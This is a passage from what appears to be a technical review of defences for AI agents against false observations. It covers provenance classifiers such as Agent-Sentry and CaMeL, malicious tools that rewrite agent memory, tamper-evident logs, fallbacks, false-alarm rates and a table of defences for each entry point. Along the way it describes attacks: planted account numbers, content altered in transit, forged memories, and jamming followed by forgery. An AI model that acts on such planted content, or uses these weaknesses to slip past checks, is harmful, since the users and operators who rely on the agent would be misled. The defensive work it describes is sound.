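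Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier, one trained by machine learning and one based on rules. They used runs from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and from a larger benchmark of their own.

| Data for fitting the system | Data for testing it | Classifier | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | Other runs from the new benchmark | Learned | 96.8% | 96.4% |
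| New benchmark | Other runs from the new benchmark | Rules | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| New benchmark | Existing benchmarks | Learned | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| New benchmark | Existing benchmarks | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | Other runs from the existing benchmarks | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | The same runs | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The figures in the last row, which the paper's abstract gives, are too favourable because the system had already processed the test runs. The drop to 64.4% is more informative. Prompts in the existing benchmarks often tell the agent to pay a bill using whatever account number it finds in a file. A legitimate account number and a planted one then come from the same untrusted source, so provenance does little to distinguish them.

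Stricter systems block too many ordinary runs. CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request and keeps untrusted data from changing them. It blocked 99.3% of attacks on the existing benchmarks but allowed only 31.0% of ordinary runs.

These results are for prompt injection and are less informative about false evidence. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Sentry will not reliably catch a convincing fake invoice that contains an attacker's account number. They also exclude attacks that alter retrieved content in transit, such as those in Zhan and colleagues' tests, where the adversary sits between the tool and the agent. If someone changed the plant database's reply on its way to the tank agent, the false withdrawal would still be attributed to the database.

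Another weakness is that the model itself reports the source of each value. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports, for example by searching untrusted emails for a value that the model attributes to the user. According to the paper, such checks make the system less dependent on the model's reports but don't remove the dependence. The paper suggests a separate tracking system as future work.

### Logs and checks outside the agent's reach

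An agent also needs an accurate record of what it has done, but in many systems its tools can alter that record. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that an installed tool inherits the agent's access to files, including the agent's memory. A malicious tool can therefore add false entries or delete true ones while appearing to do a useful job. The researchers used language models to write such tools for an average of 1 to 3 cents each. Existing detectors missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

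A harness can write every command to a log that neither the model nor its tools can change. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that if someone alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. The harness needs to store the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or an attacker could change an entry and recompute all the fingerprints that follow.

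Before each action, the harness compares the text it is about to send to the model with this log. If someone has deleted the tank agent's last command to add water, the harness detects the gap before the agent repeats the command. It would also detect a planted reply, or a false memory that the user has already approved a payment. Hu and colleagues' experiments show why such a log is useful but did not test one. The defence fails if the attacker controls the harness.

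A protected log records which commands the agent sent, but not what effect those commands had. In the faulty-browser experiment, for example, the log would contain clicks that never reached the page. So the agent has to confirm important results through a separate source. After ordering 10 cm of water, the tank agent could read a second gauge with its own connection. Before paying an invoice with a new account number, an agent could ask the supplier to confirm the number, using contact details from its own records rather than the invoice.

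The second route must be independent of the first. The repeated searches in Yang and colleagues' tests were not, so they helped little.

### Acting on a suspicion

When an agent or its harness detects signs that an observation may be false, the agent needs a fallback, a safer way of operating that does not depend on that observation. The right fallback depends on the system. A tank controller can close its inlet for a while, and a ship can slow down and navigate by radar and landmarks. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its crew needs another means of navigation.

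An untested fallback may not work when the agent needs it. At Buncefield, the independent switch that should have stopped the filling failed. In the January 2026 incident, the command to abandon the exercise also failed. Operators can find such faults by deliberately triggering the fallback, preferably on the equipment and software the agent will use.

Limits on irreversible actions can prevent harm even if nobody suspects that an observation is false. Suppose a person measures the tank's level as 50 cm, which is 8 cm below the rim. A separate device on the inlet lets in at most 8 cm of water until someone measures again. If the gauge reads 10 cm low, the controller tries to add 10 cm, but the device stops the flow at 8 cm and the tank does not overflow. The device doesn't depend on the gauge, though it does need an accurate measure of how much water it has let in.

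The limit also adds work in normal operation. If the plant uses 20 cm of water a day, someone must measure the level at least two more times during the day to replace it all.

A language-model agent can run in a harness that lets it read and draft freely but requires new evidence or a person's approval before it deletes, publishes or pays. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a block of this kind prevented most of the damage to finished work. The harness has to enforce the limit, because a model that misjudges its situation may also misjudge whether an instruction applies.

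Handing over to a person helps only if that person can find out something the agent cannot. The operators at Natanz saw the same recorded readings as the control program, so asking them to check the pressure on their screens would have achieved nothing. A useful handover identifies the observation in doubt and the actions that depend on it, and suggests a check that uses a different channel. The harness should start the handover itself where it can, because models rarely warn users about results they doubt. The fallback must keep the system safe until the person responds.

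### False alarms and deliberate triggers

Attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 runs contains an attack and Agent-Sentry performs as well as it did in its best test. In 100,000 runs, it would block about 97 of the 100 attacks, but also about 3,600 ordinary runs. That is about 37 false alarms for every attack blocked. At the rates in the table's third row, there would be about 390 false alarms for every attack blocked.

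Reviewers who face so many false alarms may start to approve everything. Designers can reduce the number of alarms by checking only actions that are hard to undo, as Agent-Sentry does. They can also reduce the work each alarm creates, for example by having the agent repeat a measurement before it calls anyone. Using the median of several readings avoids the problem within its limits, because it reduces the effect of a false reading without anyone having to identify it.

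An attacker may also trigger a fallback on purpose. If the tank controller closes its inlet whenever two gauges disagree, someone who can falsify one gauge can cut off the plant's water. A controller that used the median of three gauges and requested a repair would keep the water flowing. Where no such option exists, designers have to compare the damage from an unnecessary shutdown with the damage the shutdown is meant to prevent.

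A fallback is more dangerous when it makes the agent easier to deceive. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (November 2026) reported a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade OSNMA. If a receiver accepts unsigned messages whenever it can't verify signed ones, an attacker could jam the signals and then send forgeries. A safer receiver would mark its position as unverified, and the ship would rely on other instruments. Similarly, an agent that cannot reach its protected log should stop taking irreversible actions until the log is available again, rather than fall back on a memory file that its tools can edit.

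### Defences for each entry point

The table lists the main defences for each entry point, including those from earlier sections, and the assumption that each one needs.

| Entry point | Defence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Median of several readings | Fewer than half of the readings are false, counting all those on a compromised channel |
| Sensor | Secure state estimation | The designers know how the plant behaves, and enough sensors remain honest |
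| Sensor | Signed readings and protected hardware | The key is secret, and the sensor is measuring the right thing |
| Sensor | Watermarking and anomaly detection | The attacker cannot both see the agent's full commands and simulate the plant |
| Sensor | Robust training | False observations stay within the perturbation budget used in training |
| Reward | Feedback from several sources | Most sources are accurate about each state |
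| Tool result | Provenance tracking | The system identifies sources correctly, and nobody alters content in transit |
| Tool result | Confirmation through a separate route | The attacker does not control both routes |
| Stored memory | Comparison with a protected log | The harness is sound, and the log covers the event in question |
| Stored memory | Training on examples of planted memories | New attacks resemble those in training |
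| The agent's own output | Comparison with a protected log | The attacker does not control the harness |
| Description of its situation | A stated scope, with network limits that operators have tested | The operators are honest and know which systems are real |
| Any of these | Limits on irreversible actions and a tested fallback | The limit and the fallback do not depend on the false observation |
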